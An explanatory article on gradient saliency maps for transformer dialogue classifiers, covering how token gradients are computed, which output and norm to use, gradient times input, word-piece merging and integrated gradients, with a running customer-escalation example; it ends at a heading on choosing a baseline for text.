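# Gradient saliency maps for transformer classifiers of dialogue, and why token gradients are hard to interpret

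## What a saliency map of a dialogue classifier shows

A gradient saliency map displays importance scores for a single prediction of a neural network. When the input is text, each token (a word or a piece of a word) gets one score, which measures how strongly the network's output would respond to a small change in the vector that represents that token. Software usually shows the scores as shading over the text, with brighter shading for higher scores.

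A dialogue classifier assigns a label to a conversation or to one turn in it, such as the speaker's emotion, the customer's intent, or whether a message breaks a rule. Most are now transformers, the kind of network behind large language models. Small ones remain in use because they are fast and cheap to run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a practitioner's guide drafted with AI help, lists customer-support triage and content moderation among their uses. It says a decision typically takes 10 to 70 milliseconds, compared with half a second to five seconds for a large language model, though these times vary considerably with hardware and input length.

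Take a classifier that sorts customer-service exchanges into "needs escalation" and "does not need escalation". Its input is this:

"[CLS] Customer: The refund never came. [SEP] Agent: Sorry, it will arrive Friday. [SEP]"

Suppose the output is "needs escalation", and the map is brightest at "never" and at the last [SEP], a separator that nobody in the conversation wrote. Only "never" looks like a reason for the label, yet the same calculation produced both scores. Whether a bright token explains why the model chose the label depends on how the model computes the label from the tokens.

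### From tokens to hidden states

Many dialogue classifiers start from BERT, a transformer that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained on books and Wikipedia. BERT has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, and the software splits any word outside it into smaller pieces. If every word of the example is in the vocabulary, the example comes to 19 tokens. The software adds seven of these: [CLS], two [SEP]s, and the two speaker labels with their colons. Of the other 12, three are the speakers' punctuation and nine are the words they said.

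[CLS] and [SEP] are special tokens, which exist only to organise the input. The software also adds the speaker labels, but they consist of ordinary vocabulary.

Each token enters the network as an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT. The embedding is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position in the sequence, and one for its segment (the first or second text). The full stops after "came" and "Friday" therefore enter as different vectors, although they are the same token.

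The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller BERT. Each layer applies attention and then a feed-forward network to compute a new vector for each position, called the hidden state.

Attention is the step that moves information between positions. In the design of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the network multiplies each position's vector by learned matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ depends on how well the query at $i$ matches the key at $j$:

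$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the weights for each $i$ add up to 1. If the weight from "came" to "never" is 0.7, the value at "never" makes up most of the mixture at "came". A layer runs several of these calculations, called attention heads, in parallel. The feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately.

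The network adds each step's output to that step's input, so neither step overwrites what was there before. This is called a residual connection. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at a position the residual stream. It is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers so far have added. The paper describes an attention head as copying information from one token's stream into another's, where it stays unless a later layer removes it.

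Layer normalisation complicates this picture somewhat. It subtracts the mean of a vector's components, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. This keeps the numbers in a workable range, but a change in one component then alters all the others. The original transformer normalises after every addition, and BERT follows its design closely, so BERT's residual stream is a plain sum only if we set aside the repeated rescaling. Elhage and colleagues set it aside and worked with small, simplified models.

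With each layer, the hidden state at a word's position mixes in more information about other words. By the last layer, the hidden state at "never" carries information about its neighbours, and information about "never" may be held at [CLS] or a separator. The saliency map still assigns its scores to the original input tokens.

### From hidden states to a label

Developers turn BERT into a classifier by adding one small layer on top and training the whole network further on labelled examples, a step called fine-tuning. The new layer multiplies the final hidden state at [CLS] by a weight matrix to get one raw score, or logit, per label. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. With two labels, the new layer adds only 1,536 weights to BERT's 110 million parameters.

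The readout position is the one whose final hidden state goes into this layer. Training on the escalation labels makes the earlier layers bring the relevant information there. Before fine-tuning, the [CLS] vector is not a meaningful representation of the sentence, as Devlin and colleagues note.

The lecture notes *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) say that classifiers usually use either a special classification token or an aggregate of all the tokens, such as their average. If the classifier averages all 19 positions in the example, labels, separators and punctuation make up 10/19 of the weight in the average.

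BERT is an encoder, so every position can use information from every other. Most models behind chatbots are decoders, in which a position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. A [CLS] at the front of a decoder would have access only to itself, so developers read the label from the last token, the only one with access to the whole conversation. In the example, that would be the final [SEP].

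A decoder can also generate its label as text. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that all such models continue a sequence of tokens, whether or not they were trained for chat. The developer appends a question such as "Does this need escalation?", and the score to explain is then the logit of "yes" as the next token.

### How a conversation becomes one sequence

A transformer takes a single sequence, so that sequence has to mark a conversation's turns and speakers. BERT's input format allows two texts separated by a [SEP] token, which suits a two-turn exchange. *Schema-Guided User Satisfaction Modeling for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2023) uses this format almost as the running example does: [CLS], the user's utterance, [SEP], the system's reply. Because BERT limits input length, the paper's model encodes a long dialogue one exchange at a time and joins the resulting [CLS] vectors.

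In *TOD-BERT*, Wu, Hoi and colleagues (2020) instead joined all the turns of a dialogue into one sequence. They added two new tokens to mark the start of each user turn and each system turn, and trained the model further on about 100,000 task-oriented dialogues, such as restaurant bookings.

Speaker labels can also be ordinary words. In *EmoBERTa*, Kim and Vossen (2021) built a classifier for the emotion of one utterance in a conversation. They put the speaker's name before each utterance and separators around the utterance being classified, then added earlier and later turns until the sequence reached the model's limit of 512 tokens. When they trained the same model without the names, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy out of 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms) fell from 65.61 to 65.07 on dialogues from the television series *Friends*. On a set of two-person conversations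 between actors, it fell from 67.42 to 64.02.

Kim and Vossen assigned the names in the second set at random, so the names' meanings can't have helped. Presumably the names helped by showing which utterances belonged to the same person. A bright "Customer" in the running example could therefore make sense, even though the word is unrelated to refunds.

Chat models use role markers, special tokens that show where a message begins and whether it comes from the user, the assistant or the developer. The markers differ from model to model, and Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models* warns that using the wrong ones makes performance much worse. OpenAI (2025) states that its open-weight gpt-oss models will not work correctly without their conversation format. A special token that is bright in a saliency map is therefore not necessarily noise, even though no speaker wrote it. Some special tokens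 are attention sinks, which receive much attention and contribute little content, but whether a token is one depends on the model and layer and has to be established by examining the model's internals.

### Gradients, from pixels to words

The gradient of the "needs escalation" logit $s$ with respect to the embedding $e$ of "never" is a vector of 768 numbers, one for each component of $e$. Each number is the rate at which $s$ changes as that component changes and everything else stays fixed. If the number for some component is 0.3, raising that component by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.003. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes the gradients for all 19 tokens in one backward pass. This gives 14,592 numbers, which must be reduced to one score per token to make the map.

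The gradient applies only to this prediction. In another conversation, "never" would have a different gradient because the vectors around it would differ. BERT also adds the token, position and segment vectors together, so the gradient with respect to each of the three is identical. We therefore can't tell from a large gradient at "never" whether the classifier is responding to the word or to its place in the sequence.

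The method came to text from image recognition. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) began with a classifier whose class score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is more complicated, but a weighted sum approximates its class score near any given image, and the weights in that sum are the gradient. They interpreted the pixels with large gradients as those that "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most". They credited a similar technique to Baehrens and colleagues, who had applied it to Bayesian classification in 2010.

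Images offered a rough check, because people can see where the object in a photograph is. Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to draw boxes around objects in a public competition and got 46.4% of the images wrong. The winner, which had trained on object locations, got 29.9% wrong. This was a respectable result for a method without that training. It shows that the bright pixels tend to lie on the object, but a network that relied partly on the background could still pass such a test.

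In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) applied the method to words. They trained three recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sentence word by word, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. For "I hate the movie", all three gave "hate" high scores. For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest network gave high scores only to words in the second clause, but classified the sentence as very negative. When Li and colleagues gave the same network "though the plot is interesting" alone, it labelled the clause positive with high confidence. The negative label must therefore have come from the first clause, despite its low scores. They took this as a limit of the method itself, which approximates a highly non-linear function by its slope at one point.

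*Interpreting Neural Networks to Improve Politeness Comprehension* (2016) was an early application of saliency maps to something like dialogue. It mapped a classifier of written requests, many of them between Wikipedia editors. In one polite request, "help" was much brighter than "please" or "could you". The paper's explanation is that Wikipedia requests are essentially requests for help, and that asking for help reduces social distance. This may well be right, but if "please" had been brightest, that would have been even easier to explain.

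### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argued that researchers were confusing two properties of explanations, faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to produce its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. The paper described a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case. It gave the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that does not match the model's computation.

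They also imagined a heat map that marks random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this map than without it, because a sensible-looking map would signal a correct answer, but its marks would have nothing to do with how the model worked. So a map that looks sensible or helps people isn't necessarily faithful. By the same reasoning, a map that marks mostly separators and full stops isn't necessarily unfaithful.

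A pattern that accompanies an error may not have caused it. Kim and Vossen looked at which tokens received the most attention from the readout position in 20 of the *Friends* dialogues. The current speaker's name was always among the top ten when the prediction was correct, but only 60% of the time when it was wrong. In one misclassified dialogue, the attention fell on scattered punctuation, and they wrote that this led to the error. This is possible, but they did not test whether changing the attention would change the prediction. An input that the model handles badly for some other reason could produce both the error and the odd pattern. They studied attention weights, but the same objection applies to gradients.

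Researchers can measure plausibility directly by asking people to mark the important words and comparing their marks with the map. But Chiang and Lee (2022) found in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* that the marks depend on the instructions. Annotators marked the fewest words when told to pick those whose removal would lower their confidence in the answer.

Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody has an independent record of the model's reasons to check a map against. Researchers rely on indirect measures, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that these can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Jacovi and Goldberg had already proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, arguing that any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. A map might then be faithful enough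 for one task or kind of input but not for another.

*Salience Maps for Text*, a tutorial for Google's model-inspection software, the Learning Interpretability Tool, shows that a token's high score does not reveal the reason for a prediction. In its example, two gradient-based methods give "actress" and "her" significant scores in a negative film review. To test whether the classifier is sexist, the tutorial replaces the words with "actor" and "his". The prediction stays the same, with about the same confidence, so the gender of the words did not drive this label. The classifier may still have used the words, since "actor" could have the same effect on the prediction as "actress".

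A bright "never" in the refund conversation similarly means that the logit is sensitive to that embedding, but the map alone doesn't show whether the negation is what matters. Changing the sentence to "The refund finally came" and rerunning the classifier would be a first test.

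## Computing one score per token from the gradient

Replacing "never" with "finally" tests one change to the refund conversation, whereas a gradient approximates the effect of every small change to every token's vector. Converting the gradient into one score per token involves several choices, and two reasonable sets of choices can rank the same tokens in opposite orders.

### The procedure

Chiang and Lee used a standard version of the method when they compared maps of BERT with people's marks. For the 19 tokens of the refund conversation, it looks like this in pseudocode:

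```
ids    = tokenize(conversation)      # 19 token numbers
X      = embedding_table[ids]        # 19 vectors of 768 numbers
logits = model(X)                    # forward pass: one raw score per label
s      = choose_output(logits)       # e.g. the "needs escalation" logit
G      = gradient(s, X)              # backward pass: 19 vectors of 768 numbers

for i in 1..19:
    score[i] = reduce(G[i], X[i])    # e.g. the length of G[i]

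score  = merge_word_pieces(score)
map    = score / max(abs(score))     # scale for display
```

The model adds the position and segment vectors itself during the forward pass. Computing saliency does not update the network's weights, whereas training does. A saliency program should switch off dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of the network, or the map will differ from run to run.

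*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) points out that computing the gradient takes one line of code in a framework like TensorFlow. One could also estimate the gradient by raising one component of one embedding by a tiny amount, rerunning the model, and dividing the change in the output by the change in the component. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) accordingly describes gradients as the limit of ever smaller perturbations. For the refund conversation, estimating the full gradient this way would take 14,592 extra runs instead of one backward pass.

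Computing the gradient also requires choosing which label to explain. Chiang and Lee differentiated the logit of the correct label, while Simonyan and colleagues used the class with the highest score. These are the same label when the classifier is right. When it is wrong, the map for the predicted label can help explain the mistake, and the map for the correct label shows which tokens could most easily have raised that label's score.

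### Differentiating at the embedding

A token's number identifies its entry in the vocabulary and has no meaning as a quantity. If "never" is number 2,196 in BERT's vocabulary, number 2,197 could be any word, and there is no number 2,196.01, so the model's output has no derivative with respect to the token number. The embedding is the earliest point in the network where a small change makes sense, because the rest of the calculation is ordinary arithmetic on its 768 components.

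For a change $\delta$ in the embedding $x$ of one token, the gradient $g$ gives the approximation

$$s(x + \delta) \approx s(x) + g \cdot \delta$$

which becomes exact as $\delta$ shrinks to nothing. To estimate the effect of replacing the token with another one whose embedding is $x'$, set $\delta = x' - x$. HotFlip, one of the text generators in the Learning Interpretability Tool, uses estimates of this kind to find promising word swaps.

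Token embeddings are usually far apart, so a small step from the embedding of "never" leads to a vector that belongs to no token and that the model never received as input in training. The model's behaviour there is a by-product of what it learned from real token embeddings. The direction in which the logit rises fastest may not lead to any word either. A high gradient at "never" therefore means that the logit changes quickly around that embedding, but every plausible replacement for the word might still leave the label unchanged.

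### Choosing the output to explain

The escalation classifier has a logit $s_1$ for "needs escalation" and a logit $s_0$ for "does not need escalation". A program could differentiate $s_1$, the difference $z = s_1 - s_0$, the probability $p$ of escalation, or the loss, which is the quantity that training minimises. With two labels, the softmax function simplifies to

$$p = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_0}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

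Differentiating this with respect to $z$ gives

$$\frac{dp}{dz} = \frac{e^{-z}}{(1 + e^{-z})^2} = p(1-p)$$

because $1 - p = e^{-z}/(1 + e^{-z})$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the probability at any token $i$ is then $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the logit difference:

$$\nabla_{x_i} p = p(1-p)\, \nabla_{x_i} z$$

The factor is the same for all 19 tokens because $p$ is a single probability for the whole conversation. It is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. A confident prediction therefore has small probability gradients at every token, but the ranking of the tokens does not change, and scaling the map for display removes the factor. The factor matters when a developer averages unscaled maps over many conversations, because uncertain predictions dominate the average. It also matters for integrated gradients, which average gradients over many points with different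 values of $p$.

If $g_1$ and $g_0$ are the gradients of the two logits at a token, the options compare as follows when "needs escalation" is the correct label:

| Output to explain | Gradient at the token |
|---|---|
| Logit $s_1$ | $g_1$ |
| Logit difference $s_1 - s_0$ | $g_1 - g_0$ |
| Probability $p$ | $p(1-p)(g_1 - g_0)$ |
| Log-probability $\log p$ | $(1-p)(g_1 - g_0)$ |
| Loss $-\log p$ | $-(1-p)(g_1 - g_0)$ |

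If the score is the length of the gradient, every output except the single logit gives the same map. If the scores are signed, the loss reverses their signs but changes nothing else. Some two-label classifiers compute only one raw score and turn it directly into a probability. For these, the logit is already the difference, so it gives the same map as the other outputs.

In the usual BERT classifier with one logit per label, the gradient of each logit can change arbitrarily without affecting the predicted probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) showed why in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same function of the input to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. The loss also stays the same, so training does not directly favor one version over another. They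 concluded that individual logit gradients are "meaningless on their own".

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrated this with an image classifier altered so that one corner of the image had a strong and equal effect on every class's logit. The alteration did not change the classifier's probabilities. It badly distorted maps based on logits but left maps based on probabilities unchanged.

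Logits can share a component even in a classifier that nobody has tampered with. If the last [SEP] in the refund conversation raised both logits equally, it would be bright in a map of $s_1$ and dark in a map of $s_1 - s_0$, and it would have no influence on the label. When a separator looks suspiciously bright, computing both maps is a quick way to check for this.

Srinivas and Fleuret tried to explain why logit gradients look sensible when nothing in the loss seems to require it. They hypothesized that a classifier's logits also capture, unintentionally, how typical an input is of each class. When they trained image classifiers to make the logits capture this better or worse, the gradients became more or less informative accordingly. If this carries over to text, a saliency map of the escalation logit may partly show what makes a conversation typical of escalated cases, including features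 that other cases also have.

#### More than two labels

With more labels, the probability mixes several logits, and the mixture can reorder the tokens. Lerma and Lucas (2023) derive the gradient in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* For a class $c$, one can write it as

$$\nabla p_c = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k \left(\nabla s_c - \nabla s_k\right)$$

Each rival class $k$ contributes the difference between the logit gradients of $c$ and $k$, weighted by the rival's probability. Suppose the classifier gives "escalate", "follow up" and "close" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and each embedding has only one component. The gradients of the three logits are 1.0, 0.8 and −0.5 at token A, and 0.5, −0.5 and 0 at token B. Token A scores twice as high as B if the score is the gradient of the "escalate" logit. If the score is the gradient of the probability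 of "escalate", A scores 0.126 and B scores 0.21, because a change to A's embedding that raises the "escalate" logit raises the "follow up" logit almost as much.

Because of these weights, a confident classifier's map is also mostly a comparison between the predicted label and the runner-up. If three labels have probabilities of 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005, the runner-up gets three quarters of the weight.

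Researchers disagree about whether this mixing is desirable. Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits when they generated images to maximise a class's score, since a probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. Interpreto, an open-source library for explaining Hugging Face models, uses logits by default for a similar reason, which Poché and colleagues describe as softmax "coupl[ing] classes". *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), however, proves a version of the formula above for Grad-CAM, an image heatmap method, and treats the subtraction as an advantage because it removes regions that a logit map can highlight even when they support another class just as much.

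Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, except for methods that work poorly when gradients become very small. They tried log-probabilities in a few image methods and mostly saw no noticeable difference. In a plain gradient map, switching to log-probabilities cannot change the relative token scores, because the gradient of $\log p_c$ is the gradient of $p_c$ divided by $p_c$, which again rescales every token equally.

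Using the difference between two chosen logits avoids both the shared component and the unplanned mixture. It also makes the question explicit, such as why the classifier chose "escalate" over "follow up". In contrastive explanations, the second label is called the foil. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (2023) applies contrastive explanations to classifiers, and *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) applies them to a language model's next word.

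The subtraction has to come before the norm. If the two logits have gradients of (3, 4) and (−3, −4) at a token, both gradients have length 5, and subtracting the lengths gives 0. The gradient of the difference is (6, 8), which has length 10. A small change to the token's embedding that raises one logit lowers the other, so 10 is the sensible score. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) defines a contrastive score in general as one score minus another, but its formula for gradient norms correctly subtracts the outputs first.

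### When the label is text

A decoder that generates "yes" or "no" as text has no separate output for each label. It picks each token from a probability distribution over its vocabulary, and a gradient cannot pass through that discrete choice. The developer therefore fixes the label text in advance, feeds it to the model after the conversation and the question (called teacher forcing), and differentiates the log-probability the model assigns to it.

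For the one-token label "yes", the log-probability and its gradient are

$$\log p_{\text{yes}} = s_{\text{yes}} - \log \sum_v e^{s_v}, \qquad \nabla \log p_{\text{yes}} = \nabla s_{\text{yes}} - \sum_v p_v \nabla s_v$$

where $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. The rivals of "yes" now include "no", but also "Yes", "The" and every other way to begin a reply. Part of the map may therefore reflect whether the model answers in the requested format. The words "Does this need escalation?" could be bright simply because they make a yes-or-no answer likely. Differentiating $\log p_{\text{yes}} - \log p_{\text{no}}$ removes this effect, since the sum over the vocabulary cancels and leaves $s_{\text{yes}} - s_{\text{no}}$.

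A longer label needs a sum. If the label is "needs escalation" and each word is one token, its log-probability is

$$\log p(\text{needs} \mid \text{input}) + \log p(\text{escalation} \mid \text{input}, \text{needs})$$

*Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes Sequence Salience, a part of the Learning Interpretability Tool that handles such cases and works with open-weight decoders such as Gemma and Llama 2. The user selects which output tokens to explain, and the program scores all the tokens before them. If the user selects only "escalation", "needs" counts as input and gets its own score. "Needs" may well be the brightest token, because few words are likely to follow it in this setting.

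The user can also supply a label that the model did not choose. Tenney and colleagues note that the user is then asking what would make the model predict this label, instead of why it predicted the one it did.

When the model writes out its reasoning before the label, the gradient calculation treats that reasoning as fixed text. If the customer's first message led the model to write "the customer is angry", and that sentence led it to answer "yes", a map for "yes" may give the sentence a high score and the message a low one. Explaining how the conversation produced the sentence requires a second map, with the sentence as the target.

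### From a vector to a number

Simonyan and colleagues faced a small version of the next problem. A pixel in a colour image has three gradients, one each for red, green and blue, and they kept the largest in absolute value. A BERT token has 768, and researchers have used several ways to reduce them to a single score. For a gradient $g$ with $d$ components and an embedding $x$, the common ones are:

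$$\text{L1 norm} = \sum_{k=1}^{d} |g_k|, \qquad \text{L2 norm} = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{d} g_k^2}$$

$$\text{signed mean} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} g_k, \qquad \text{gradient times input} = \sum_{k=1}^{d} g_k x_k$$

The L2 norm is the gradient's ordinary length, and "gradient norm" usually means this one. Multiplied by a small step length, it gives the most that a step of that length can raise the output. The L1 norm, multiplied by a small amount, gives the most the output can rise when each component may change by up to that amount. The two norms often rank tokens the same way, but a gradient of (1, 0) scores higher than one of (0.6, 0.6) by the L2 norm, 1.0 to 0.85, and lower by the L1 norm, 1.0 to 1.2. Papers can be inconsistent about which they used. For example, the appendix of *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, specifies the L2 norm in one sentence and the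 L1 norm in the next.

The signed mean is harder to justify. It measures how the output changes when all the embedding's components rise by the same amount, and there is no reason to expect that direction to be meaningful. Positive and negative gradient components also cancel, so a token with a large gradient can score zero.

In BERT they cancel completely. BERT applies layer normalisation to the sum of the token, position and segment vectors before its first layer, and this subtracts the mean of the components. Adding the same amount to all 768 components therefore has no effect on the output, which means that the components of the gradient must add up to zero. Any signed mean that a program reports for BERT's embeddings is rounding error. This may help explain why the mean did so badly on BERT when Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested several reductions in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*

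Layer normalisation also divides by the standard deviation, so doubling the sum of the token, position and segment vectors has practically no effect. If $x$ is that sum, gradient times input is therefore practically zero for every token. The score becomes usable when $x$ is the token's own vector alone. It then estimates the effect of shrinking that vector while the position and segment vectors stay fixed.

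#### Why multiply by the input?

A gradient describes what a change would do, and leaves out how much of the input there is to begin with. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate the difference in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* with a formula for an investor's capital after ten years:

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, so an extra dollar adds far more to the final capital if it goes into the second. But if the investor has put $1,000 into the first and $10 into the second, the first contributes $1,050 of the final capital and the second contributes $100. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives these contributions.

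Bastings and Filippova say that a gradient norm measures "sensitivity", and they use "saliency" only for what gradient times input and related methods measure. Most other writers use "saliency" for both, including in the name "saliency map".

In the investment formula, zero means investing nothing, but an embedding has no natural zero because the vector of zeros does not stand for an absent word. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows that the choice of zero matters. It compared two image classifiers that gave the same outputs, one using pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other using the same values shifted to run from −1 to 0. Their gradients were identical, but their maps of gradient times input differed.

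### A worked example

Suppose embeddings had only two components, and the "needs escalation" logit had the following gradients. The numbers are invented.

| Token | Embedding $x$ | Gradient $g$ | L1 norm | L2 norm | Signed sum | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund | (2, 1) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| never | (0.5, −1) | (−0.8, −0.6) | 1.4 | 1.0 | −1.4 | 0.2 |
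| [SEP] | (0.1, 0.2) | (1.2, −1.6) | 2.8 | 2.0 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

For "never", the L2 norm is $\sqrt{0.64 + 0.36} = 1.0$, and gradient times input is $(-0.8)(0.5) + (-0.6)(-1) = 0.2$. [SEP] ranks first by the L2 norm and last by gradient times input, and the reverse is true for "refund".

The L2 norm measures how much a small change to a token's vector could raise the logit. A step of length 0.01 in the best direction raises it by about 0.005 at "refund", 0.01 at "never" and 0.02 at [SEP]. Taking the norm doesn't use the tokens' own vectors, and the best direction may not lead to any real token.

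Gradient times input estimates how the logit would change if a token's vector shrank slightly. Shrinking the vector of "refund" by 1% lowers the logit by about 0.01. The same change to "never" lowers it by 0.002, and to [SEP] raises it by 0.002. The gradient at [SEP] is four times as long as the one at "refund", but the embedding of [SEP] is only a tenth as long and points partly against its gradient.

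If the logit were a weighted sum, these rates would hold all the way to zero, and "refund" would contribute 1.0 to it. In a transformer, the gradient changes as the input moves toward zero. The integrated gradients method is meant to correct for this by averaging the gradient at points between a baseline and the actual input.

The same numbers can be used to estimate the effect of a word swap. If "finally" had the embedding (−0.5, 1), replacing "never" with it would be a step of (−1, 2). The estimated change in the logit is $(-0.8)(-1) + (-0.6)(2) = -0.4$, which would count against escalation, as expected. But the step has length 2.2, twice that of the vector for "never", so the estimate could easily be wrong.

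Reversals like this also happen in real models. Bastings and colleagues show a film review classified by BERT in which the token "eastwood" gets the highest score by the L2 norm and the lowest by gradient times input. A developer who wanted to know whether the classifier relied on actors' names would get opposite impressions from the two maps. Both calculations are correct, but "importance" is too vague to describe what either one measures.

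A method's name does not tell you which score it computes. Chiang and Lee's "Gradient" is an L2 norm. Interpreto's documentation for *Saliency* cites Simonyan and colleagues, but the method multiplies gradients by embeddings by default.

### From scores to a display

Each piece of a split word has its own score. Suppose BERT splits "chargeback" into "charge" and "back", with L2 norms of 0.6 and 0.2, and the word "late" scores 0.5. Chiang and Lee take the maximum, which gives "chargeback" 0.6. Interpreto takes the mean by default, which gives 0.4 and ranks "chargeback" below "late". Sequence Salience adds the scores, which gives 0.8.

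For gradient times input, adding the scores of a word's pieces is natural because the sum estimates the effect of shrinking all the pieces together. For L2 norms, the equivalent is to join the pieces' gradients into one long vector and take its length. Two pieces with norms 0.6 and 0.2 then give a score of $\sqrt{0.36 + 0.04} \approx 0.63$. Plain addition favours words with many pieces, and this bias grows when adding scores over whole sentences or turns. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that sums over many tokens may look too important, though they did not find this a major problem in the cases they tried.

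The last step is to scale the scores. The Learning Interpretability Tool shows L2 norms in purple on a scale from 0 to 1, and signed scores from red to green on a scale from −1 to 1. According to its tutorial, a positive score is a sign that removing the token would lower the model's confidence in the class. This is a reasonable first guess, but removing a token also shifts the positions of all later tokens, which gradient times input does not account for.

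If the program divides by the largest score, every map has a token at full brightness, even when the output hardly responds to any token. Zhang and colleagues make the scores add up to 1, so each is a share of the total. This works for norms, but signed scores can add up to nearly zero, and dividing by such a small total would make them very large. With either method, a token may be twice as bright in one conversation as in another even though its unscaled score is lower in the first.

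Hiding tokens also changes the map. Interpreto shows scores by word by default, because word pieces and special tokens can be hard to interpret, and has a separate setting for all tokens. In the worked example, dividing the L2 norms by the largest gives 0.25 for "refund", 0.5 for "never" and 1.0 for [SEP]. If a program drops [SEP] before scaling, "never" rises to 1.0 and "refund" to 0.5. The map then appears to single out the negation and omits the token with the largest gradient.

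## Where raw gradients misstate a token's contribution, and the proposed corrections

The gradient at "never" measures how a tiny change to the token's embedding would affect the escalation logit, but readers of a saliency map usually want to know how much of that logit is due to "never". The two can differ because the logit has levelled off, its slope changes sharply between nearby points, the network rescales its vectors, or part of the logit has no effect on the label. Researchers have proposed corrections for all four problems, but each requires a choice that can also distort the map.

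### Saturation and integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the levelling-off with a function of one variable:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

The function $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input, even though the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0. Similarly, if a customer has complained five times in a conversation, the classifier's escalation logit may be about as high as it can go. A small change to any one complaint then has almost no effect, so all five get low scores in the saliency map.

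Their correction, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for missing information. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real input and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. For text, a token's score is the sum of the scores for the 768 components of its embedding.

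The scores always add up in this way, a property known as completeness:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

Suppose the escalation logit is 3.2 for the refund conversation and 0.2 for the baseline. The token scores then add up to 3.0, so a score of 1.5 for "never" accounts for half of the difference. A gradient norm is not measured in logits, so it can't be read as a share of that difference.

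Programs approximate the integral with an average over a number of points, each of which needs its own forward and backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the sum against the correct total every time and adding points if they disagree. Simpler scores remain in use partly because they take less computation. *ABLE* (2026), which compares language models by how strongly each question token affects each possible answer, uses gradient times input by default because that method needs only one forward and backward pass per sample.

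Completeness fixes the sum of the inputs' scores but not how that sum is divided among them. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives $x_1$ the entire score of 1, because $x_1$ is the smaller value everywhere on the straight line after the baseline. Switching the inputs on one at a time and averaging over the two possible orders gives each of them 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these results "somewhat subjective". They argue for the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs that have equal values and play identical roles.

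In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue more generally that every way of dividing up a prediction relies on assumptions, and that asking which of two attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers. That seems right for the example above, where both divisions are reasonable. Some choices are still better than others, however, and the baseline is an especially awkward choice for text.

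#### Choosing a baseline for text

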